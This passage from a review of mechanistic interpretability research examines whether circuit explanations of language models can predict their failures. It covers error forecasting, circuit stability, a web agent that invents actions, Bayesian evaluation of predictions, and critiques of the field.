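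1. Run the model on the new problem, and record its answer and the activity that carries the intermediate result.
2. Insert this activity into runs on other problems, which the model is known to answer correctly.
3. Measure how probable the original answer is in these runs, and average the results.

Suppose the model answers "yes" to a new question. Huang and colleagues test whether the intermediate result caused that answer by inserting the result into the model's processing of other inputs. If it did, the model should say "yes" there too, whatever the surrounding text, and they predict that the original answer is right. If the original answer came from some quirk of the wording, the insertion should have little effect, and they predict that the answer is wrong.

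The other method, value probing, trains a classifier to read the value of the intermediate result. It then uses the distance from the boundary between possible values to estimate how likely the answer is to be right.

Huang and colleagues compared these methods with confidence scores and ordinary probes on five tasks, including name prediction and general-knowledge questions. Confidence scores use the probability the model assigns to its answer. Ordinary probes read internal activity that the researcher chooses without knowing what it does.

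On familiar inputs, the new methods did about as well as confidence scores or slightly better. The difference was larger on inputs in an unusual form, such as prices in lira instead of dollars or names from another language. On these inputs, counterfactual simulation improved the average AUC by 13.84% over the earlier methods. This is fairly good evidence that knowing the mechanism helps, because the ordinary probes also used the model's activity, but without information about which parts were relevant.

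Counterfactual simulation assumes that a model's usual mechanism gives right answers. An arithmetic model that looks only two digit pairs ahead gets 445 + 555 wrong using its usual mechanism. The answer would presumably survive being transferred to another problem, so the method would predict that it was right. The method is suited to errors that occur because a mechanism isn't working. A failure set covers errors like this one, which the mechanism produces when it works as usual.

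Combining the two seems natural. A researcher could use the failure set to flag inputs that the algorithm can't handle, then use counterfactual simulation to look for errors among the rest.

### The shape of a computation

In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025) try to detect errors without knowing the mechanism behind them. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct writes out its reasoning in steps, such as "15 + 7 = 22", and they classify each step as right or wrong.

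The method first replaces the model's MLP layers with transcoders, which are easier to interpret. For each step, it then builds an attribution graph, which shows how the active features influence one another and the output. It uses this graph to calculate several numbers, including how many features are active, how strongly they are active, which layers they are in, and how densely they connect. A classifier learns which combinations of these numbers tend to accompany an error.

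They compared it with methods that use the output probabilities or the model's internal activity. The table gives the AUC on each task and the share of correct steps a method wrongly flags when it catches 95% of the errors. The best alternative can be a different method in each column.

| Task | Graph AUC | Best alternative AUC | Right steps flagged by graph method | Right steps flagged by best alternative |
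|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical expressions | 0.76 | 0.59 | 79% | 88% |
| Multi-step arithmetic | 0.92 | 0.76 | 37% | 63% |
| School mathematics problems | 0.70 | 0.63 | 80% | 86% |

The graph clearly contains information about errors that the alternatives missed. But errors are so rare on some tasks that even a good ranking would be hard to use. Only 0.2% of the steps in the logical expressions were wrong. Among 1,000 steps, the classifier would have to flag about 790 correct steps to be reasonably sure of catching the two wrong ones. Zhao and colleagues present the method as a research tool and think it takes too much computation for routine checking.

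The classifier uses parts of a circuit analysis without using an explanation of what algorithm the model follows. A graph with an unusual number of active features doesn't indicate which wrong answer to expect. The patterns also differed greatly between tasks, so a classifier trained on arithmetic may be of little use for logic.

Zhao and colleagues report correcting some faulty reasoning by changing individual features their analysis had identified. This suggests that some of the patterns reflect causes of the errors. The result could help researchers explain the errors, although the original forecast doesn't explain them.

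Simple classifiers on the model's average activity scored only about 0.54 on arithmetic, barely above guessing, whereas in the GPT-2 audit a simple classifier on the raw residual stream did as well as the interpretable features. Most of the GPT-2 failures were due to one word, which is easy to read from the residual stream. Arithmetic mistakes are probably harder to detect in the model's activity.

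### Circuits that change between similar problems

Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, predicts which groups of problems a model will do poorly on, rather than individual errors. Sun reasons that a model with one general method should use much the same circuit throughout a task. If the circuit changes when it shouldn't, the model may be relying on several narrower methods.

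Sun tested this on Gemma-2 2B by having it add two numbers of one to eight digits each. For each of the 64 combinations of lengths, he measured the importance of every edge in the model and ranked the edges. He then calculated the correlation between the rankings for different combinations.

At a correlation threshold of 0.6, the problems fell into roughly five groups. Problems with the longer number first were mostly grouped separately from those with it second, although the order doesn't affect the sum. If the model uses separate methods for the two orders, its accuracy could differ between them. When adding a six-digit and a three-digit number, the model got 63% of problems right with the six-digit number first and 41% with the three-digit number first.

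Sums of two numbers of equal length also formed a separate group. The model was right on 22% of sums of two eight-digit numbers but on only 6% when the second number had seven digits. Someone who judged difficulty only by the number of digits would have expected the opposite.

This method's scores are correlations between circuits, and Sun compares them with accuracy group by group. Sun doesn't test a competing predictor, such as the model's confidence or its accuracy on a few sample problems. Measuring accuracy directly would be easier for addition, so the method is worthwhile only if it saves effort or reveals something else.

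A changed circuit is a warning only if the researcher already knows that the two groups of problems should be solved the same way. In phi-1.5, adding brackets changed the circuit for logical expressions that contain only "not", where brackets make no difference to the answer, and accuracy fell by 40%. The circuit also changed for expressions with both "and" and "not", but Sun regards that change as desirable because brackets can alter the answer.

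The link between circuit stability and accuracy is still mainly a correlation. Sun compares which circuit edges matter, without working out the algorithm they implement, and doesn't predict particular wrong answers. Asking Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B to reason in steps on questions about sports increased both accuracy and circuit stability, but that doesn't show that the stability caused the higher accuracy.

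### A web agent that invents buttons

Most of these studies use short, uniform tasks. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (Aghzal, Geva and colleagues, 2026) examines a more realistic setting, in which Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct operates live websites. At each step, the model receives a description of the page and a list of available actions, and has to choose an action from the list. It often chooses one that isn't there. When asked to find a 2022 Tesla Model 3 on a car dealer's website, for instance, it tried to type into a search box that wasn't available.

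Of the 2,071 actions in the dataset, 32.6% were invented in this way. Aghzal and colleagues trained a linear probe on the model's activity at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything, and the probe predicted invented actions with an AUC of 0.80. They don't compare the probe with a simpler predictor, such as the model's confidence or the length of the action list, so it isn't clear how much the internal signal adds.

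The probe shows that the model's activity already differs before it writes the action, but not why. The researchers were much less successful at explaining the errors. They strengthened or weakened many combinations of attention heads and MLP layers, but the best combination corrected only 8.9% of the invented actions and spoiled 2.4% of the valid ones. No small set of components seemed to be responsible.

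Pushing the model's activations along a direction taken from a probe worked far better. Doing this as the model began to specify the page element corrected 85% of the invented actions and spoiled 7% of the valid ones. So the direction can causally affect the model's choice. But when Aghzal and colleagues changed the text format of the action list, the correction rate fell to 58%. The direction evidently depends partly on the format, so it isn't a general signal that the model is about to invent something.

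They also tried to find out which part of the prompt leads to the errors. The action list mattered more than the task description, but they couldn't identify which property of the list mattered. In about half of the valid steps, the model had used the same page element earlier and could recover it from its history, even after they corrupted the list. A circuit found on one step might therefore not describe the next.

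One of their experiments comes close to constructing a failure. For steps where the model had chosen a valid action, they removed that action from the list and ran the model again. The model invented an action in 38% of cases and otherwise chose another from the list. A good explanation would let a researcher predict which removals would cause an invented action. The probe could at least rank the removals by risk, and comparing that ranking with the results would test the probe on deliberately caused failures.

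## What a successful prediction shows about the circuit

The table below lists ten predicted failures from the studies covered so far. "Before" means the researchers say they built their test inputs from the explanation, and "unclear" means the order of events is hard to tell.

| Case | Prediction | Stated | Errors on test inputs | Errors on controls | Exact wrong answer predicted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
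| Names, GPT-2 small | Repeating the indirect object causes errors | Before | 23.4% in one study, about 11% in another | 0.4% in the first study | No |
| Names, indirect object mentioned three times | The model switches to the subject | After | No rate, but the right name led on average | – | Yes |
| Years, GPT-2 small | The model gives later years where earlier ones are correct | Unclear | No rate | No rate | No |
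| Closing a Python list | A stray "[" makes the model write "]]" | Before | One prompt | – | Yes |
| Addition, one-layer model | 445 + 555 goes wrong | Unclear | High loss, no rate | Low loss on sums like 45 + 55 | Yes, but unchecked |
| Addition, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B | The hundreds digit goes wrong when the tens add up to 9 | Unclear | 26% and 16.5% | 0% and 0.7% | No |
| Checking sums, four models | The model accepts a wrong number that appears twice | Unclear | 59.0–96.6% of pairs | 1.0–39.5% of pairs | Yes, out of two |
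| Generated pictures, CLIP | Certain objects move the label to a chosen class | Before | 5.3–22.7% of pictures | 0–1.3% with random neurons | Yes |
| Scenes, ResNet-18 | An igloo turns "corridor" into "clean room" | Before | Chosen examples | – | Yes |
| Familiar names, Claude 3.5 Haiku | The model invents a paper by a well-known researcher | After | One question | Declined for a less well-known one | No |

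These numbers don't combine into a success rate for circuit explanations. Only four of the ten cases have an error rate for both the test inputs and the controls, and three cases come from one small model. Researchers also choose behaviours that look simple enough to explain, so the cases are not a fair sample of what models do.

The rates count different things, too. In the first case, the model errs when it scores "John" above "Mary". In the sum-checking case, an error is a pair of solutions in which the model misjudges at least one. Even for a single model and task, the scoring rule can affect the error rate more than the inputs do. Moghadasi and Ghaderi found an error rate of about 20% on standard prompts, but they let the model write any word. Someone who compared that rate with the 23.4% would wrongly conclude that repeating "Mary" has almost no effect.

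A single published example is also hard to interpret without knowing how many attempts the researcher made. Suppose any pasted object has a 10% chance of changing a classifier's answer to the one the researcher wants, whether or not the explanation is right. A researcher who tries 20 objects then has an 88% chance of at least one success. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, warn that judging a method by individual examples invites cherry-picking, intentional or not.

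### How much a success should change our confidence

Suppose a researcher thinks that a circuit explanation is as likely to be right as wrong, and that the model is 90% likely to fail on a certain input if it is right. The value of seeing that failure depends on how likely it would have been anyway. Bayes' rule gives the updated probability:

posterior = (prior × p) / (prior × p + (1 − prior) × q)

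Let p be the probability of the failure if the explanation is right, and q its probability if some rival account is right. Suppose the explanation has a prior probability of 0.5 and p is 0.9. If q is 0.6, the explanation's posterior probability is 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.30) = 0.60, only slightly higher than the prior. If q is 0.05, the posterior is 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.025) ≈ 0.95.

A test that can strongly support an explanation can also count more strongly against it. If the model doesn't fail, the posterior falls to 0.20 in the first case and to about 0.10 in the second.

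Predicting the exact wrong answer is valuable because it usually makes q small. A scene classifier could give many different wrong labels to a corridor with an igloo in it, and few explanations other than the neuron's description would predict "clean room".

The value of p also depends on which version of the explanation the researcher is testing. The loose prediction, "Repeating Mary will cause some errors", is very likely to come true if the model uses repetition at all. The observed error rate of 23.4% supports this version but counts against the literal three-step algorithm, which implies a rate near 50%. A researcher who doesn't choose a version before the experiment can claim success either way.

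Leavitt and Morcos similarly argue that showing that something exists is usually weak evidence. They show what a better hypothesis looks like by rewriting a vague one in stages. A weak version is that if selective neurons matter, a network should contain some. In the strong version, removing a neuron that responds to curves should lower accuracy on round objects in proportion to how selective the neuron is. It also includes a rival hypothesis, that networks represent curves across many neurons at once. If the rival is right, removing the shared pattern should lower accuracy more than removing single neurons.

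A strong hypothesis for the name circuit could take the same form. If the S-inhibition heads cause the errors, the logit difference should fall in proportion to the attention they give the second "Mary". If the number of tokens between the two mentions of "John" causes the errors, the logit difference should vary with that number instead.

Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, call prediction the strongest form of evaluation. They want claims about a model's internals to be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive, and they judge four families of methods by these standards: sparse autoencoders, probes, attention maps, and models that route their decisions through concepts labelled by experts. In their view, none currently meets all three standards. Their example of a predicted failure, a translation model that confuses profession with gender,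 is hypothetical.

### What else could explain the repeated-name errors

Wang and colleagues' control prompts mention John again instead of Mary. Whether they rule out a rival account depends on how that account implies the prompts that repeat Mary and those that repeat John would each compare with the standard prompts.

| Rival account | Expected on the control | Expected on the test | Excluded by the control? |
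|---|---|---|---|
| Any added sentence confuses the model | More errors | More errors | Yes |
| The model favours the more frequent name | More errors | Fewer errors | Yes |
| The model favours the less frequent name | Few errors | More errors | No |
| The model avoids a name from the previous sentence | Few errors | More errors | No |
| The model matches repeated names less well over longer gaps | Few errors | More errors | No |

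The control provides strong evidence against general confusion as an explanation. Suppose that general confusion would produce errors on the test prompts with 60% probability, but would leave the controls unaffected with only 5% probability. The probability of both results is then 0.60 × 0.05 = 0.03. If the circuit explanation makes each result 90% likely, the probability of both is 0.81, and the explanation's posterior probability against this one rival is 0.81 / (0.81 + 0.03) = 0.96. The 60% and 5% are invented, but any reasonable numbers lead to much the same conclusion.

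The accounts in the last three rows, however, imply the same pattern as the circuit explanation, so the result does little to distinguish them from it. The recency account is plausible because writers usually switch to a pronoun for someone they have just mentioned. A model trained on ordinary text might therefore learn to predict "her" instead of "Mary" after a sentence about Mary. That would lower the score of "Mary" even if the model never checked for repetition.

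Other prompts can distinguish between these accounts. When prompts mentioned Mary three times and John twice, GPT-2 small still favoured Mary on average, which is already evidence against a preference for the rarer name.

To test whether recency or distance explains the errors, a researcher could put the extra sentence first: "Mary was tired. When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The rest is a standard prompt, so Mary's latest mention is in its usual place and the two mentions of John are as close together as usual. If the errors continue, neither recency nor distance can explain them. If they disappear, the original 23.4% error rate was weaker evidence for duplicate detection than it seemed. The control would begin with "John was tired" instead.

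Even perfect controls would mainly support the claim that repeating a name makes the model less likely to predict it, an effect many different circuits could produce. The S-inhibition heads' attention to the second "Mary" is better evidence for this circuit, because the explanation implies they should attend there if the extra name interferes.

### Could a search have found the same inputs?

A researcher can look for failures without knowing anything about a model's internals. A program could insert short sentences into name prompts, run the model on each, and keep the sentences that cause errors. If it tried sentences about either person in the prompt, it would probably find the repeated-name weakness almost immediately.

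The objection matters most to those who judge interpretability by its usefulness. In *Toward Transparent AI*, Räuker, Ho and colleagues (2022) reviewed more than 300 works and concluded that the field had produced few methods competitive in real applications. They wanted researchers to design methods that help engineers diagnose and debug networks, and to evaluate them by whether they do. Wang and colleagues cite this argument as their reason for building adversarial prompts. But by the same standard, a circuit explanation that took months to develop has to be more useful than a search that takes little effort, and finding one simple weakness doesn't show that it is.

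An explanation can also predict which inputs are safe. A search that finds 50 bad prompts doesn't show whether the next prompt will be bad. With an explanation of the name circuit, a researcher can work out that mentioning John again is harmless but mentioning Mary again isn't, before trying either.

That reply is good but incomplete, because someone using a search can generalise too. After seeing 50 bad prompts that all repeat the indirect object, most people would guess the rule and use it to predict which inputs are safe. The explanation has a clear advantage only when the pattern is hard to see in the outputs. Long nested lists may be such a case, since lists of the same depth can be safe or unsafe depending on their length. A long enough search would still find the pattern, though perhaps with more work.

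A fair comparison would measure this cost directly. It could work as follows:

1. Define a space of allowed inputs and hold back a random sample of them.
2. Give one team the model and a circuit explanation, and another team the model alone. Limit both to the same number of working hours and model runs, and count the hours spent finding the circuit.
3. Give a third team a plausible but false explanation, in case any explanation makes people search more carefully.
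4. Ask each team for new failing inputs and for predictions on the held-back sample, including the inputs it expects to be safe.
5. Compare the number of distinct kinds of failure, the hit rates and the accuracy of the predictions.

Several studies cover part of this design. The CLIP experiment compared neuron descriptions with class names, but not with a real search. Huang and colleagues compared mechanism-based forecasts with confidence scores, which also tests whether knowing a mechanism adds anything, but they forecast errors on given inputs and didn't construct new inputs.

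Other researchers have tested whether explanations help people predict a model's behaviour, with rather discouraging results. Leavitt and Morcos describe two studies of saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that supposedly matter most to a decision. The maps did not improve people's predictions of a model that answers questions about images in one study, and helped only weakly in the other. Räuker and colleagues report a finding that ordinary photographs that strongly activate a neuron can help people predict its responses more than artificial images generated to activate it.

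Saliency maps don't describe an algorithm, so these results may not apply to circuits, but they do show that an explanation can look informative and still help little with prediction. The experiment with three teams would test whether this is also true of circuit explanations.

### Several explanations for one behaviour

Lee and colleagues imagine a translation model trained on data in which every doctor is male and every male person is a doctor. A neuron that leads the model to use masculine words could be responding to the profession or to the gender, and both descriptions fit all the data. They lead to different predictions only for new kinds of sentence, such as one about a female doctor.

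Predicting failures works well when two descriptions of a neuron imply different failures. For example, a neuron might respond to the profession "doctor" or to male gender. A researcher can test this by running a sentence about a woman who is a doctor. If the neuron responds to the profession, the model should use the masculine form, but if it responds to gender, the neuron should stay inactive.

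In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to list every possible subnetwork, and they found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly on their own. They then tried to interpret the neurons in each circuit as logic gates and found an average of about 536 consistent interpretations per circuit, or more than 45,000 in total.

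The researchers also worked in the other direction, starting from two candidate algorithms and looking for places in the network that might implement them. An algorithm can compute XOR as "either input, but not both", for example, or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first". To test a match, they set the supposed intermediate results to new values and checked whether the network's output changed as the algorithm's would. Both algorithms passed perfectly, in 159 different placements altogether.

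A predicted failure can't distinguish between these explanations, because the network and all of the algorithms compute XOR correctly on its four possible inputs, leaving no failures to predict. The component check, at least in this form, can't distinguish between them either, since both algorithms passed a test of their internal steps.

When Méloux and colleagues widened a network's hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, up to about four gates. Language models might also have fewer interpretations for this reason, since they have to fit many tasks into the same components, but nobody can list all the circuits in a language model to check. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that the problem of multiple interpretations may not carry over from toy networks,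 but they argue that anyone who believes it disappears should show why.

The same successful prediction can support two different circuits, and a mild case of this occurs in GPT-2 small. Wang and colleagues compared their 26-head circuit with a simpler one that left out the backup and negative name movers and some of the heads that detect repetition. The simpler circuit's average logit difference was within 0.1 of the full model's, whereas the 26-head circuit's was 0.46 lower than the model's. The simpler circuit matched the model less closely than the larger one did when the researchers removed random heads or whole classes of heads from both circuit and model, which is a good reason to prefer the larger one. But both circuits implement the same three-step algorithm, so the model's errors on repeated names support them equally.

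Whether this matters depends on the purpose. Méloux and colleagues discuss the pragmatic view that an explanation only has to predict and control behaviour, so several can be acceptable at once. They illustrate it with a dispute over *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*. The paper warns that changing a model's activity can affect the output through a pathway the model doesn't normally use. The intervention then works, but the explanation based on it misrepresents the mechanism. The researchers whose method the paper criticised replied, among other things, that their explanations still allowed prediction and manipulation.

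The pragmatic view is reasonable for someone compiling a list of dangerous inputs, since two explanations that predict the same failures produce the same list. It is less satisfactory for someone who wants to repair the model, because editing the wrong component might do nothing, or might fix the tested inputs and break others.

Researchers can at least remove explanations that depend on an accident of the dataset. *Certified Circuits* describes a method that runs a discovery algorithm many times, each time on a random part of the dataset, and makes a firm decision about a component only if most of the runs agree. Suppose each run drops 90% of the examples at random, and a firm decision needs more than 90% of the runs to agree. Then, with high statistical confidence, no combination of four additions, removals or replacements in the dataset would change that decision. On GPT-2 small, the resulting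 circuits had up to 80% fewer edges than the usual ones, with equal or better accuracy.

Stability of this kind would not have prevented the problem with repeated names. Every sentence in the original dataset repeats only the subject, so replacing four of them with similar sentences changes nothing important. The researcher still has to think of a prompt that doesn't follow this pattern.

### When the model doesn't fail as predicted

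A prediction rests on more than the stated algorithm. It also assumes that the circuit is active on the new input, that nothing outside the circuit affects the answer, and that the experiment measures the right thing. When the model answers correctly after all, any of these could be at fault. A researcher can narrow down the cause with four questions:

1. Did the test use the intact model? If it used the isolated circuit, the ablation may have removed whatever would have caused the error, as happened with S2 hacking.
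2. Was the circuit active? GPT-2 small uses different components for "1732 is smaller than 17" than for its usual year comparisons. A wrong prediction there shows that the explanation has a narrower scope than its name suggests, and the account of the original sentences may still be right.
3. Did each component do what the explanation claims? If the S-inhibition heads ignore the second "Mary" because she isn't the subject of the last clause, the researcher has the right heads but has described their algorithm badly.
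4. Did the circuit push towards the wrong answer and lose? Then something outside it supplied the right one, and the researcher should look for the missing components.

Wang and colleagues illustrate the last possibility with an imaginary model that runs two circuits side by side and needs only one of them to succeed. Either circuit alone would pass a faithfulness test, so a researcher could find one and think the explanation was complete. If the two differ at all, an input that makes one fail might not make the other fail.

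When a researcher uses the isolated circuit to diagnose a failure, different ablation methods can lead to quite different conclusions about how much the circuit lacks. When Zhang and colleagues tested the 26-head name circuit, error agreement ranged from 40.6% with resample ablation to 10.0% with optimal ablation, which learns replacement values that bring the circuit's output as close as possible to the model's.

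A worse circuit can also make agreement on errors look better. On the documentation task, changing from mean to resample ablation reduced the gap between correct agreement and error agreement from 41.3 to 8.2 points for the circuit found by hand. Most of that reduction came from a drop in correct agreement, from 77.1% to 47.2%.

To help with diagnosis, Zhang and colleagues also suggest measuring the share of the model's errors on which the circuit is wrong in any way. If the circuit gives the right answer where the model fails, it probably lacks something that pushes the model towards the error. If it gives a different wrong answer, the ablation may have damaged it, or it may compute something else. When there are only two candidate answers, as in the name task, a circuit that doesn't reproduce the model's error must have given the right answer. Zhang and colleagues consider reproducing a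 model's errors a necessary but not sufficient test of a circuit.

A researcher who explains every failed prediction by saying "something outside the circuit must have corrected it" has an explanation that no result could contradict. The remedy is to treat each such explanation as a new prediction. If components outside the circuit corrected the answer, removing them should produce the predicted error on prompts that the researcher didn't use to find them. If the model actually follows a different rule, such as "avoid the subject of the last clause", that rule should predict errors on new sentences where the old rule predicted none.

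### Exceptions that a short explanation leaves out

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argue that explanations of this kind will tend to miss the inputs that matter most. A modern model's weights take up terabytes, while an explanation has to be short enough for a person to grasp. They argue that much of the model's complexity exists to handle cases that no simple rule covers, so compressing the model into a simple rule discards these edge cases, where the risks often are. They also cite the psychologist Bob Rehder, who found that explaining things leads people to look for general patterns and may cause them to overlook exceptions.

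An essay in AI Frontiers argues that a decade of methods has disappointed. In one of its examples, DeepMind researchers spent months tracing a mechanism in the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla, but the components they found performed less well when the format of the task changed slightly.

The argument conflates two kinds of exception. In the first, the model applies a simple rule where the rule gives the wrong answer. Short explanations are quite good at predicting these errors, partly because it is easy to see where a simple rule will fail. Long nested lists and repeated wrong numbers are examples. In the second, the rule gives the right answer but the model doesn't follow it, as in GPT-2 small's errors on standard name prompts.

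Hendrycks and Hiscott have a strong case about errors of that kind. Zhang and colleagues needed 63 additions to a circuit of 26 heads to reproduce most of the model's errors, and they still couldn't explain why a bone causes an error and a snack doesn't. The added detail made the circuit match the model more closely but also made it harder to summarise, which is the trade-off Hendrycks and Hiscott describe in their essay.

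A reader who replied beneath the essay questions the unit of analysis, reporting that 13 of 15 individual features in a small Llama model had almost no effect when removed, while groups of features that were active together had two to seven times the effect of the strongest single feature. Hendrycks and Hiscott themselves favour studying patterns across many neurons over tracing circuits. Both proposals still face the problem of exceptions, because a description of a large pattern is also a compression and could lose the same rare cases.

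Some of the criticism comes from people who do circuit research themselves. Arthur Conmy, who co-wrote the original name-prediction study, contributed to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025). So did Joseph Miller, William Saunders and Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who had shown how much circuits' scores depend on the choice of ablation and how badly circuits can perform on individual prompts.

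To help settle the disagreement over exceptions, a researcher could write several explanations of the same behaviour, from a single sentence to a full list of components and their interactions, and calculate the coverage of each on a large sample of ordinary errors. If coverage rose steeply with a little extra detail, short explanations would be worth refining. If it stayed near zero until the explanation was almost as complicated as the model, Hendrycks and Hiscott would be right about that behaviour.
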